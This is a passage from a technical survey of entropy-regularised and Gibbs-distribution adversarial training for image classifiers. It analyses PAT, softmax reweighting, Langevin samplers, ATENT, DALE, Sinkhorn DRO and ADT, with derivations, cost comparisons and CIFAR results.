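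The first favours images close to the clean input $x$, and the second favours images with a high loss. Their product, once normalised, is the Gibbs distribution with reference $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ and temperature $\eta=1/c_2$. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir propose to make a model robust by pushing the two distributions apart, so that few images are both close to $x$ and harmful. They prove that probabilistic robustness under $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ is at least

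$$1-\frac{\log Z_{\mathrm{vic}}-H(p_{\mathrm{dis}})-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{dis}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{vic}})}{\gamma_*},$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\gamma_*$ is the smallest value of $c_2f$ at any misclassified image. Training then maximises $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{dis}}\|p_{\mathrm{vic}})-\log Z_{\mathrm{vic}}$.

Substituting the definition of $p_{\mathrm{vic}}$ into the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{dis}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{vic}})=-H(p_{\mathrm{dis}})-c_2\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{dis}}}[f]+\log Z_{\mathrm{vic}}.$$

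The normalising constant cancels, and the objective becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{dis}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{vic}})-\log Z_{\mathrm{vic}}=-H(p_{\mathrm{dis}})-c_2\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{dis}}}[f].$$

The entropy does not depend on the model, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the expected loss under random noise. This is the high-temperature end of the entropy-penalised family, where the adversary does nothing. Since $c_2$ also cancels from the ratio, the bound reduces to Markov's inequality. If the average loss under noise is 0.1, the bound guarantees that at least 86% of perturbations leave the prediction correct.

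The divergence contributes a term equal and opposite to $-\log Z_{\mathrm{vic}}$, so the two cancel in the full objective. This also undermines Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir's interpretation of $-\log Z_{\mathrm{vic}}$ as a global regulariser that stops vulnerabilities from building up away from the clean input.

The sampling scheme is consistent with this result. It draws perturbations from the Gibbs distribution and weights each one by $\exp(-c_2f)$, which exactly cancels the tilt. In the five-perturbation example at $\eta=1$, the worst input has a Gibbs weight of 0.750, and multiplying by $\exp(-3)$ gives 0.037. The input with a loss of 0.1 has a Gibbs weight of 0.041, and multiplying by $\exp(-0.1)$ also gives 0.037. After normalisation, every perturbation has a weight of 0.2 again. As the number of perturbations per image grows, the training gradient therefore converges to the gradient of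 the average loss under noise, as the paper proves.

### Probabilistic Adversarial Training in practice

The algorithm used in the experiments has a different objective. To save computation, it generates one perturbation per image and normalises the weights across the images in a batch. With the full weights $\exp(-c_2f)$, training would then concentrate on the easiest images. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir therefore replace $c_2=0.42$ in the weights with the much smaller $\beta=0.001$.

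This leaves almost all of the tilt in place. For large batches and exact sampling, the paper proves that the update follows the gradient of the soft worst-case loss at temperature $1/(c_2-\beta)\approx2.39$, averaged over a reweighted dataset. The reweighting slightly favours less vulnerable images, with weights that differ by 1% between a loss of 0 and a loss of 10.

The paper extends its probability bound to this objective by replacing the average loss with the soft worst-case loss, which makes the bound looser. The exponential inequality gives a tighter bound from the same soft loss. For a soft loss of 0.1 at this temperature, it limits the probability of a mistake to 12.7%, compared with 14.4% from the paper's bound.

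The experiments also depart from the theory because their sampler adds very little noise. It uses Langevin dynamics, which combines gradient steps with random noise. With a step size of 0.3, sampling at the intended temperature would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.77 per pixel at each step, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The experiments used a standard deviation of 0.001, which corresponds to a temperature about 600,000 times lower. The perturbed images are therefore close to local maxima of the loss minus a distance penalty, much like those in the method of Sinha and colleagues. Typical samples from an exact sampler would look like random noise, because with $c_1=0.3$ the reference density at a pixel changes by only 26% across the range from 0 to 1.

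Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir trained ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-50-2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured probabilistic robustness with 100 random perturbations per image at four noise scales, and worst-case robustness with 20-step PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. The table gives results at the largest noise scale, 0.2. "Unweighted" means PAT without the $\exp(-\beta f)$ weights.

| Dataset and network | Probabilistic robustness: PGD training | Unweighted PAT | PAT | Accuracy under PGD: PGD training | PAT |
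|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.0% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 45.8% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 80.0% | 79.3% | 82.2% | 46.5% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 46.9% | 59.8% | 59.8% | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 59.0% | 64.0% | 67.1% | 24.0% | 17.3% |

PAT had higher probabilistic robustness than every earlier method in the comparison, in all 16 combinations of dataset, network and noise scale. It led the best of them by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points. Two variants from the same paper each narrowly beat PAT in one combination, both times on CIFAR-100. PGD training with PAT's weights did so with WRN-50-2 at noise scale 0.1, and unweighted PAT did so with ResNet-18 at noise scale 0.2. PAT's accuracy under PGD was 5 to 15 points below that of PGD training. The two methods had similar clean accuracy, for example 82.4% for PAT and 82.0% for PGD training on CIFAR-10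 with ResNet-18.

PAT has an advantage in this comparison because its training perturbations have no hard limit. The baselines trained on perturbations of at most 8/255, or about 0.03 per pixel, while the random test noise had scales of 0.1 to 0.2. Many of the reported probabilities exceed clean accuracy, which suggests that they cover only images the model already classifies correctly. A model that gets only the easiest images right can score well on such a measure.

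Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir attribute part of the improvement to the weights, which raised probabilistic robustness on CIFAR-100 with WRN-50-2 from 64.0% to 67.1%. This is a surprisingly large effect for weights that barely differ, and the weights brought no improvement on the same dataset with ResNet-18. Adding the weights to single-step training with WRN-50-2 raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 42.6% on CIFAR-10, but left it at zero on CIFAR-100. The paper doesn't report variation across repeated runs, so chance may explain much of this pattern. The comparison between PAT and PGD training depends less on the weights, since unweighted PAT was also ahead on three of the four combinations in the table.

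The method also needs a lot of compute. It takes 100 gradient steps to generate each perturbation, compared with 10 for the baselines, and a 100-epoch run on CIFAR-10 takes about 12 hours on a single RTX 5090.

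## Training with the Gibbs distribution

The gradient of the soft worst-case loss is the ordinary loss gradient averaged over the Gibbs distribution $Q_\eta$. A training step therefore needs perturbations drawn from $Q_\eta$, or a weighted average that approximates this expectation. Exact sampling is infeasible for a neural network on a ball with thousands of dimensions, so every practical method uses an approximation. Some methods draw random perturbations and reweight them, some move perturbations along the loss gradient with added noise, and some fit a simpler distribution to $Q_\eta$.

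### Reweighting random perturbations

The most direct method, which Wang, Gao and Xie use in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, samples the reference distribution $\nu$. For each training input:

1. Draw $m$ perturbations $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ from $\nu$ and compute their losses $f_1,\dots,f_m$.
2. Give each perturbation the softmax weight $w_j=\exp(f_j/\eta)/\sum_k\exp(f_k/\eta)$.
3. Update the model with $\sum_j w_j\nabla_\theta f_j$, treating the weights as constants.

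The method does not differentiate the loss with respect to the input. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Regularized Robust Optimization*, Piat, Fadili and colleagues also replace the inner maximum with an entropy-regularised version and estimate the resulting integral by Monte Carlo.

The corresponding estimate of the soft worst-case loss is

$$\hat V_m=\eta\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\exp(f_j/\eta)\Big).$$

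The sample mean inside the logarithm is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality $\hat V_m$ is too low on average. With a single draw, $\hat V_1$ is just the loss at that draw, and its expectation is the average loss under random noise, whatever the temperature. For the five perturbations with losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 3 at $\eta=1$, one draw gives 0.96 on average and two draws give 1.19, while $V_1$ is 1.68. For large $m$, a second-order expansion of the logarithm gives

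$$V_\eta-\mathbb{E}[\hat V_m]\approx\frac{\eta}{2m}\,\mathrm{Var}_\nu\Big(\frac{dQ_\eta}{d\nu}\Big).$$

The variance is 1.90 in this example, so 100 draws leave a bias of about 0.01.

The weighted gradient in step 3 is the exact gradient of $\hat V_m$. Training with a fixed $m$ therefore minimises the expectation of $\hat V_m$, which lies between the average loss and $V_\eta$. The bias relative to $V_\eta$ shrinks only when $m$ increases, however long the training runs.

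### Removing the bias with multilevel Monte Carlo

Wang, Gao and Xie reduce the bias without paying for a large $m$ at every step. Let $g_\ell$ be the softmax-weighted gradient from $2^\ell$ draws. Its expectation at the highest level $L$ is a telescoping sum, the expectation of $g_0$ plus the expected change from each level to the next. Multilevel Monte Carlo estimates one randomly chosen term of this sum:

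1. Pick a level $\ell$ between 0 and $L$ with probability $p_\ell$ proportional to $2^{-\ell}$.
2. Draw $2^\ell$ perturbations from $\nu$.
3. If $\ell>0$, compute the softmax-weighted gradient on all the draws and subtract the average of the gradients from the two halves. If $\ell=0$, use the gradient at the single draw.
4. Divide the result by $p_\ell$ and use it to update the model.

Dividing by $p_\ell$ makes the expectation equal to the whole sum, so the estimate has the same bias as one from $2^L$ draws. With $L=10$, it has the bias of a 1,024-draw estimate but uses 5.5 draws on average. An occasional step is very noisy, because the top level comes up about once in 2,000 steps and its result is then multiplied by about 2,000. The variance stays finite because the difference in step 3 shrinks in proportion to $2^{-\ell}$ once $\ell$ is large enough.

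Suppose training should reach a point where the expected squared gradient norm is at most $\omega^2$. For a smooth non-convex loss, stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of $\omega^{-4}$ steps. Plain reweighting needs $m$ of order $1/\omega$ to keep the bias below $\omega$, so it takes on the order of $\omega^{-5}$ draws in total. The multilevel version needs only about $\log(1/\omega)$ draws per step, so its total is $\omega^{-4}$ up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible rate for general non-convex stochastic optimisation. For convex losses and an error of $\omega$ in the objective, the corresponding totals are $\omega^{-3}$ for plain reweighting and $\omega^{-2}$ for the multilevel version.

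These rates assume that the loss is bounded and well-behaved in $\theta$. Wang regards boundedness as restrictive and notes that recent methods without it converge more slowly. The rates are also stated for a fixed temperature $\eta$. For losses between 0 and $B$, the density ratio $dQ_\eta/d\nu$ can be as large as $\exp(B/\eta)$, and the constants in the rates can include a factor of this kind.

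### How many random perturbations it takes

The KL divergence $K=\mathrm{KL}(Q_\eta\|\nu)$ determines how many draws reweighting needs. Write $\zeta=dQ_\eta/d\nu$. Under $Q_\eta$, the average of $\log\zeta$ is $K$. Suppose that $\log\zeta$ is also within $t$ of $K$ with probability close to 1, and let $A$ be the set of perturbations where $\zeta\ge e^{K-t}$. Then $A$ contains nearly all of the Gibbs distribution, but

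$$1\;\ge\;Q_\eta(A)=\mathbb{E}_\nu[\zeta\,\mathbf 1_A]\;\ge\;e^{K-t}\,\nu(A),$$

so its probability under $\nu$ is at most $e^{-(K-t)}$. If $m$ is far below $e^{K-t}$, random draws almost certainly miss $A$, and no choice of weights can recover what they missed.

Conversely, a sample size $m$ well above $e^{K+t}$ is enough. Where $\zeta\le e^{K+t}$, the second moment $\mathbb{E}_\nu[\zeta^2]=\mathbb{E}_{Q_\eta}[\zeta]$ is at most $e^{K+t}$, so the sample average of $\zeta$ has variance at most $e^{K+t}/m$. The required sample size is therefore about $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(Q_\eta\|\nu))$, to within a factor of $e^t$.

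For the linear loss on 784 pixels with equal gradients and a largest rise of 3 nats, the divergence has a closed form. With $a=3/(784\,\eta)$, it is

$$K=784\Big(a\coth a-1-\log\frac{\sinh a}{a}\Big).$$

| Temperature $\eta$ | Soft rise (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | Draws needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.190 | 19 | $10^8$ |
| 0.001 | 1.40 | 815 | $10^{354}$ |
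| 0.00089 | 1.50 | 906 | $10^{393}$ |

In the last row, $V_\eta$ reaches half the maximum rise. The log density ratio has a standard deviation of only 28 nats there, so allowing for $t$ does not change the conclusion. Reweighting takes little computation only at temperatures where the adversary has almost no effect.

With 1,000 draws at $\eta=0.00089$, the largest sampled rise is about 0.2 nats. The softmax gives that draw nearly all the weight, so the estimated soft rise is also about 0.2 nats instead of 1.5. A million draws increase the estimate to only about 0.3 nats, while one gradient-sign step reaches the full 3-nat rise. The multilevel scheme doesn't help either, because the differences between levels start to shrink only once $2^\ell$ exceeds the required sample size.

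Equal gradients are the hardest case of this kind. If only one pixel had a nonzero gradient, reaching half the maximum would require a divergence of only 1.16 nats, and a handful of draws would be enough.

A common diagnostic computed from the weights is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_jw_j^2$, which reaches its maximum of $m$ when all weights are equal. It can be misleading, because if every draw misses a small region of high loss, the sampled losses may be almost identical, and the effective sample size is then close to $m$.

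### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics uses the loss gradient to find the regions that random draws miss. Let $n$ be the density of the reference distribution and $s$ a small step size.

1. Start from the clean input or a random perturbation $z$.
2. Update $z\leftarrow z+s\big(\nabla f(z)+\eta\nabla\log n(z)\big)+\sqrt{2s\eta}\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise.
3. Repeat until the distribution of $z$ has settled.
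4. Update the model with $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(z)$, holding $z$ fixed.

The gradient term pushes probability towards high losses, and the noise spreads it out. For a density $q$, the gradient term moves probability at a rate $q\,(\nabla f+\eta\nabla\log n)$, and the noise moves it at a rate $-\eta\nabla q$. If $q$ is the Gibbs density, proportional to $n\exp(f/\eta)$, then $\eta\nabla q=q\,(\nabla f+\eta\nabla\log n)$, so the two flows cancel at every point and the density is stationary.

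In continuous time, Langevin dynamics also steadily decrease $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,Q_\eta)$, where $p$ is the current distribution of $z$. The adversary's penalised objective at $p$ equals $V_\eta - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,Q_\eta)$, so the dynamics steadily increase it.

The update also gives the temperature of a published algorithm, which is $\sigma^2/(2s)$ if the step size is $s$ and the noise in each step has standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel.

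### From Langevin dynamics to PGD

With a uniform reference on a ball, $\nabla\log n$ is zero inside the ball, so the update needs only a rule for the boundary. If we set the noise to zero and project back into the ball, the update becomes projected gradient ascent. PGD for an $\ell_\infty$ ball also replaces the gradient with its sign.

Despite this resemblance, PGD does not sample from the Gibbs distribution at a very low temperature. As $\eta$ falls to zero, $Q_\eta$ concentrates on the global maximisers of the loss, while noiseless ascent stops at the first local maximum it reaches. The two agree only if the sampler has time to cross between peaks before the noise vanishes. The time to cross a dip of depth $h$ in the loss grows roughly like $\exp(h/\eta)$, which is about 500 million for a dip of 1 nat at $\eta=0.05$.

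Projection also changes the distribution, because clipping each pixel to its permitted range leaves some pixels exactly on the boundary, where a uniform distribution has no mass. With a flat loss and noise of $0.1\rho$ per step, about 7% of the pixels are on the boundary at any time. Smaller steps reduce this share but take longer to explore the ball.

Taking the sign of the gradient distorts the sampling more, because every pixel then moves by the same amount however large its gradient is. The temperature formula $\sigma^2/(2s)$ no longer applies, and the stationary distribution is generally not the Gibbs distribution.

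### ATENT

Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, introduced a Langevin method called ATENT, short for adversarial training with entropy. They borrowed the idea from Entropy-SGD, which averages over perturbations of a network's weights, and moved it to the input. For $\ell_2$ attacks, their target density is

$$q(x')\propto\exp\Big(f(x')-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|x'-x\|_2^2\Big).$$

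This is a Gibbs distribution at temperature 1 whose reference is a Gaussian around $x$ with variance $1/\gamma$. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start from the clean image plus a small random perturbation.
2. Repeat $x'\leftarrow x'+s\big(\nabla f(x')+\gamma(x-x')\big)+\sqrt{2s}\,\varepsilon\,\xi$ for $K$ steps.
3. After each step, blend the new loss into a running average, giving the new loss a weight of 0.9.
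4. Update the model with the gradient of this average, holding the perturbed images fixed.

Sampling from the stated density requires $\varepsilon=1$. Jagatap and colleagues mostly used $\varepsilon=0.001$, a temperature of $\varepsilon^2=10^{-6}$. On MNIST they took 40 steps of size 0.25, so the accumulated noise has a length of about 0.13, compared with an attack radius of 2. With these settings, ATENT is close to noiseless gradient ascent with a distance penalty.

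Sampling the stated density would have produced perturbations far too large for MNIST. With $\gamma=0.05$, the reference has a standard deviation of about 4.5 per pixel, while pixel values range from 0 to 1. A typical draw would lie at a distance of about 125 from the clean image. Jagatap and colleagues instead chose $\gamma$ so that the perturbations after $K$ steps had about the same length as those of competing methods, which ties $\gamma$ to the attack radius rather than to the density.

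One experiment used much more noise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 per step, to prepare a network for randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input. At a step size of 0.02, this gives a temperature of 0.36. But the sampler took only ten steps, over which the distance penalty pulls the image back by about 1%, so the sampler's output depends mainly on the starting point, the local gradient and the latest noise.

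For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the target density penalises the largest change to any pixel. The gradient of that penalty acts on one pixel at a time, and training failed to converge. Jagatap and colleagues therefore dropped the penalty from the update and clipped only at the last step, which worked better in their tests than clipping at every step. The printed formula clips the last increment instead of the total perturbation, so it does not by itself keep the image inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball. Training used 10 steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST.

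The algorithm also does not follow the gradient of the stated objective, the Gibbs-averaged loss $\mathbb{E}_q[f]$. At temperature 1, that gradient is $\mathbb{E}_q[(1+f-\mathbb{E}_q[f])\nabla_\theta f]$, which includes the covariance term from the changing weights. The appendix gives $\mathbb{E}_q[(1+f)\nabla_\theta f]$, which omits the derivative of the normalising constant. The algorithm instead differentiates the losses at fixed samples, which estimates $\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla_\theta f]$, the gradient of the soft worst-case loss. This mismatch is fortunate, because lowering the Gibbs-averaged loss can mean raising the loss on mild perturbations.

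*A distributional robustness perspective on adversarial training with the ∞-Wasserstein distance* (Regniez, Gidel and Berard, 2021) starts from a hard ball constraint on perturbations instead of a distance penalty. It adds entropy to the $\infty$-Wasserstein problem and proposes using Langevin sampling to draw adversarial examples from the resulting distribution.

### DALE

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, reach a sampler from a different direction. They treat "the loss is at most $t$ at every perturbation" as infinitely many constraints, one for each perturbation. The Lagrange multipliers of these constraints form a probability density over perturbations. The density they derive is

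$$\lambda^*(\delta)=\frac{\max(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\,0)}{\gamma},$$

the truncated linear form that also solves the problem with a quadratic penalty. It is not a Gibbs density. When the maximisers of the loss have zero volume, no density attains the maximum, so $\lambda^*$ can be optimal only under a limit on how concentrated the density may be. The constant $\gamma$ sets that limit, and as it falls to zero the density collapses onto the worst perturbations.

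Since $\mu$ and $\gamma$ are unknown, Robey and colleagues set $\mu=0$, a choice they call over-smoothed. The density is then proportional to the loss itself. This gives the worst input a weight of 0.625 in the five-perturbation example, but has much less effect in high dimensions. For the 784-pixel linear loss, with the clean loss set to 3 so that the loss stays non-negative throughout the ball, the average loss under this density is only about 0.001 nats above the clean loss.

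The training algorithm, dual adversarial learning (DALE), works as follows:

1. Start each perturbation $\delta$ at zero.
2. For a set number of steps, update $\delta\leftarrow\Pi\big(\delta+s\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla\log f(x+\delta)+\sqrt{2sT}\,\xi\big)\big)$, where $\xi$ is Laplace noise and $\Pi$ projects into the perturbation set.
3. Update the model with the loss gradient at $x+\delta$ plus a multiple of the gradient of the clean loss.
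4. After each pass through the data, raise that multiple if the average clean loss exceeds a chosen limit, and lower it otherwise.

Step 4 is a separate contribution from the sampler. It replaces a hand-tuned weight on clean accuracy with a Lagrange multiplier.

The sampler in step 2 is much closer to PGD than to the stated density. Without noise it is exactly PGD from the clean input, because the loss and its logarithm have gradients with the same sign. With noise, if a pixel's log-loss gradient is a small constant $g$ and the noise scale is $b=\sqrt{2sT}$, the pixel moves up with probability about $1/2+g/(2b)$ and down otherwise. The log density of its long-run distribution then rises at a rate of $2g/(bs)$, while the target's rises at a rate of $g$. Matching the target would require $b=2/s$. At $s=0.01$ and $T=1$, that is 200, but the update uses 0.14, so the long-run log density is about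 1,400 times as steep as intended.

This helps explain how DALE can train networks that withstand strong attacks even though its stated density is mild. Its success is evidence that noisy PGD combined with an adaptive weight on the clean loss works, but it provides little evidence about sampling in proportion to the loss.

DALE also updates the model by averaging loss gradients at fixed perturbations. With exact samples from a density proportional to the loss, the average for one input would be $\mathbb{E}_\nu[f\nabla_\theta f]/\mathbb{E}_\nu[f]$. This has the same direction as the gradient of the mean squared loss, but the scale factor differs between inputs. In general, the update is not the gradient of any single function of the losses.

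### Langevin sampling for Sinkhorn DRO

Wang provides convergence guarantees for Langevin training, with Sinkhorn DRO as the objective. The sampler targets the Sinkhorn worst-case density around each input, at temperature $\lambda\varepsilon$, with half the squared distance as the transport cost and the multiplier $\lambda$ fixed in advance. The double-loop algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Pick a training input $x_i$ at random and draw $z$ from a Gaussian around it with variance $\varepsilon$ in every direction.
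2. Repeat $z\leftarrow z+s\big(\nabla f(z)/\lambda+x_i-z\big)+\sqrt{2s\varepsilon}\,\xi$ until $z$ is close to a draw from the worst-case density.
3. Update the model with $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(z)$.

With $\varepsilon=0$, step 2 becomes the inner search of Sinha and colleagues, whose guarantee needs a large penalty $\lambda$. Wang's guarantee doesn't need a large $\lambda$ because noise can move the sampler between peaks.

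Wang formulates the problem in two levels, with the Gibbs-averaged loss at the upper level and the sampling problems at the lower level. The accompanying gradient, $\mathbb{E}_{Q_\eta}[\nabla_\theta f]$, omits the covariance term, so it is the gradient of the Sinkhorn dual rather than of the Gibbs-averaged loss. The Sinkhorn dual is the right objective.

The speed of the sampler depends on a log-Sobolev constant $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ guarantees that the distribution of $z$ approaches its target faster. If the losses span a range of at most $B$, Wang proves the guarantee with

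$$\alpha=\frac1\varepsilon\exp\Big(-\frac{4B}{\lambda\varepsilon}\Big).$$

Entropy regularisation removes the concavity condition, but the number of Langevin steps in the theorem then depends exponentially on the temperature. It grows like $1/\alpha^3$, and so like $\exp(12B/(\lambda\varepsilon))$. For $B=3$ and a temperature of 1, that factor is about $4\times10^{15}$. The step count is an upper bound, and real samplers may converge far sooner, but this isn't guaranteed by the theorem.

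A second condition is more useful when the adversary is weak. If the gradient of the loss never exceeds $M$ in length, the bound on $1/\alpha$ grows only linearly with the dimension, multiplied by a factor of $\exp(M^2/(2\lambda^2\varepsilon))$. The paper gives this factor as $\exp(M^2/(2\lambda^2))$, which is correct for $\varepsilon=1$; the general form follows from rescaling the input. The exponent equals the KL divergence of the Gibbs distribution for a linear loss with gradient length $M$, so the same exponential appears here and in the sample size for reweighting. For a linear loss the bound is very pessimistic, because the target is a Gaussian and Langevin dynamics reach it quickly from any reasonable start.

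Bringing $z$ within a Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the target takes on the order of $\delta^{-2}$ steps, and the remaining error biases the model's gradient by an amount proportional to $\delta$. Reaching a gradient norm of $\omega$ takes $\omega^{-4}$ model updates with $\delta$ of order $\omega$, so the total is about $\omega^{-6}$ gradient evaluations. For small $\omega$, this is more than the $\omega^{-4}$ that multilevel reweighting needs, but this approach does not require a bounded loss.

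Running a long inner loop for every model update is wasteful when the model barely changes between updates. Wang's single-loop algorithm keeps the samples instead:

1. Store one or more perturbed copies, called particles, of every training input.
2. At each iteration, pick a minibatch and move its particles by a single Langevin step.
3. Average the loss gradients at the minibatch's particles, blend the result into a running average from earlier iterations, and update the model with that running average.

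The paper's introduction gives a rate of $\omega^{-4}$ iterations for this algorithm, but the theorem gives a total complexity of $\omega^{-6}$ multiplied by $n/b$, where $n$ is the number of training inputs and $b$ is the minibatch size. The step sizes in the theorem lead to $\omega^{-6}$. With 50,000 inputs and minibatches of 128, $n/b$ is about 390. The single loop is therefore slower than the double loop in theory. The analysis also assumes infinitely many particles per input, although Wang's experiments with finitely many still converged. Wang suspects that the proof technique accounts for part of the gap to $\omega^{-4}$.

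The method is appealing in practice because each iteration needs only one Langevin step per particle. Storing one particle for each of 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels takes about 600 megabytes in single precision. Each particle moves only about once per pass through the data, so after 100 passes it has taken about 100 steps while its target distribution kept changing.

The experimental settings suggest that the particles were far from the stated density. Wang tuned the regularisation so that the average perturbation was at most 4% of the average image length. MNIST images with pixels from 0 to 1 have a length of at most 28, which limits the average perturbation to about 1.1. But at $\varepsilon=0.1$, one of the settings used, the reference noise alone has a typical length of about 8.9.

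### Fitting a parametric distribution

Adversarial distributional training (ADT), the method of Dong and colleagues, replaces sampling with optimisation. The adversary chooses the best distribution from a family that is easy to sample. In the basic version, each training input has its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for every pixel:

1. Draw Gaussian noise $r$ and form the perturbation $\delta=\rho\tanh(\mu+\sigma r)$, pixel by pixel. The hyperbolic tangent squashes the Gaussian into the $\ell_\infty$ ball.
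2. Compute the loss at $x+\delta$ minus $\eta$ times the log density of $\delta$, which has a closed form.
3. Average over $k$ draws and take a gradient step that raises this average, differentiating through $\delta$ to reach $\mu$ and $\sigma$.
4. After $T$ such steps, hold $\mu$ and $\sigma$ fixed, draw new perturbations and update the model with their loss gradients.

By the identity behind the Gibbs formula, the best member of the family is the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\eta)$. Statisticians call this kind of fitting variational inference and use it to approximate a posterior distribution whose normalising constant they cannot compute. The adversary likewise cannot compute the normalising constant of $Q_\eta$.

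For the 784-pixel linear loss, the squashed Gaussian approximates the exact Gibbs distribution very well, and both treat the pixels independently. At $\eta=0.00089$, the best squashed Gaussian is within about 0.03 nats of the exact distribution per pixel. As a result, the adversary loses about 0.02 nats over the whole image, out of a soft rise of 1.5. Reweighting would need around $10^{393}$ draws at the same temperature. The parametric adversary avoids this because the gradient gives the direction in which to shift all 784 means at once.

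The fit is not exact even when the loss is flat and the Gibbs distribution is uniform. The closest squashed Gaussian then has a standard deviation of about 0.87 before squashing and a divergence of about 0.009 nats per pixel. This adds up to 29 nats on a CIFAR-10 image, or 0.29 nats of the objective at $\eta=0.01$. The gap makes the fitted objective a loose estimate of $V_\eta$, but does not by itself affect the training gradient.

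Correlations between pixels cause a more serious error. Suppose an attack works if the adversary adds a certain pattern to the image or subtracts it, but fails if it mixes the two. The Gibbs distribution covers both working versions, but a squashed Gaussian with independent pixels must either concentrate on one or spread over mixtures that fail. Its objective is also non-concave in $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the optimisation can stop at a poor local solution, as PGD can.

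The amortised version of ADT uses one generator network for all inputs. The network takes an image and returns $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in a single pass, replacing the inner loop of $T$ steps. Training alternates between updating the generator and the classifier. Because the generator has to produce good distributions for every input while the classifier keeps changing, its $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are usually worse than individually optimised ones.

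The implicit version feeds random numbers $u$ into the generator together with the image, and the generator returns the perturbation directly. Such a network can represent correlated pixels and several separate attacks. But the density of its output generally has no usable formula, so Dong and colleagues replace the entropy term with a lower bound, computed using a second network trained to recover $u$ from the perturbation. If this network succeeds, different random inputs must be producing different perturbations.

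This substitute rewards diversity, but it need not equal the entropy on the ball. If $u$ has fewer dimensions than the image, the generator's outputs lie on a surface with zero volume. Their KL divergence from the uniform distribution is then infinite, so the exact penalty would exclude such a generator however varied its attacks. The implicit version is therefore best understood as diverse adversarial training rather than an approximation to $Q_\eta$ with a known error.

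### Cost per training step

Most of the computation in all these methods is passing data through the classifier. The table lists the number of gradient evaluations for each training input in one model update. The methods use input gradients to change the perturbation and parameter gradients to change the model.

| Method | Input gradients | Parameter gradients |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training with $K$ steps | $K$, often 10 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST | 1 |
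| Softmax reweighting with $m$ draws | 0 | $m$ |
| Multilevel reweighting, $L=10$ | 0 | 5.5 on average, at most 1,024 |
| ATENT | 10 on CIFAR-10, 40 on MNIST | Up to one per step |
| DALE with $K$ steps | $K$ | 2, one of them for the clean loss |
| Wang, double loop | As many as the sampler needs | 1 |
| Wang, single loop | 1 per particle | 1 per particle |
| ADT, squashed Gaussian | $T\times k$ | 1 per draw in the model update |
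| ADT, amortised or implicit | 1 per draw, plus the generator's own passes | 1 per draw |

Softmax reweighting can avoid computing most of its parameter gradients. After computing the $m$ losses, the program picks one perturbation at random, choosing the $j$th with probability $w_j$, and differentiates only that perturbation's loss. The expected update is the same, but noisier. All $m$ losses must still be computed, but they do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can compute them in parallel, whereas PGD and Langevin steps must run in sequence.

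ATENT and DALE need about as much compute as PGD training with the same number of steps, since drawing the noise adds little to a pass through the network. Fitting squashed Gaussians takes $k$ times as much compute as PGD for the same number of steps. With ten steps and $k = 5$ draws per step, it needs 50 input gradients instead of 10. The amortised version avoids this extra compute and can need less than multi-step PGD if the generator is small.

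## Experiments against standard adversarial training

In 2020, Dong and colleagues compared the squashed-Gaussian, amortised and implicit versions of adversarial distributional training (ADT) with PGD training on CIFAR-10, at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255.

Each model was tested with six attacks, including PGD with 20 and 100 steps, PGD on a different loss, and an attack on the network's internal features. An image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all six. This strict rule made a large difference for feature scattering, a rival defence, which kept 70.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 37.4% under all six attacks.

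| Baseline and network | Attack | Baseline | Squashed Gaussian | Amortised | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, WRN-28-10 | Worst of six | 48.26% | 50.56% | 50.04% | 49.81% |
| Better-tuned PGD training, WRN-34-10 | 100-step PGD | 54.20% | 55.01% | 54.58% | 54.43% |
| TRADES with $\beta=1$, WRN-34-10 | Worst of six | 47.75% | 49.05% | 50.78% | 50.14% |
| TRADES with $\beta=6$, WRN-34-10 | Worst of six | 52.64% | 54.21% | 54.09% | 53.66% |

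ADT made these gains while its clean accuracy stayed within 0.02 points of the baseline or rose by up to 1.75 points. The squashed Gaussian also raised worst-case accuracy from 24.5% to 27.1% on CIFAR-100 and, at a radius of 4/255, from 73.4% to 75.6% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

In the second row of the table, both methods use training settings from Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, who showed in 2020 that early stopping and suitable weight decay improve PGD training. ADT's lead against a 100-step PGD attack shrank from 2.3 points to 0.8. The new settings and a larger network raised the accuracy of plain PGD training by 4.8 points, about twice as much as ADT had added to the weaker baseline.

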